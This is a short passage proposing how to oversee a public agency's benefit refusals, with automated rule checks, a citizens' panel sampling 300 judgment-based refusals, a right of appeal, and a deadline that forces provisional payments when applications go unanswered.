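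Separating the two kinds of steps would make oversight much quicker. Suppose the agency issues 10,000 refusals a month, of which 3,000 involve a judgment. A program checks the rules, sums and cited records in all 10,000. A citizens' panel then reads a random 300 of the judgments at 20 minutes each, which takes 100 hours. Reading every refusal would take more than 3,300 hours. From the sample, the panel could estimate how often it would disagree with the agency's judgments, to within about 6 percentage points. People whose cases the panel did not read would still need a right to appeal.

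The agency could avoid all these checks by not answering applications, since it would then have no refusal to justify. The law would also need to set a deadline after which the agency had to start provisional payments.
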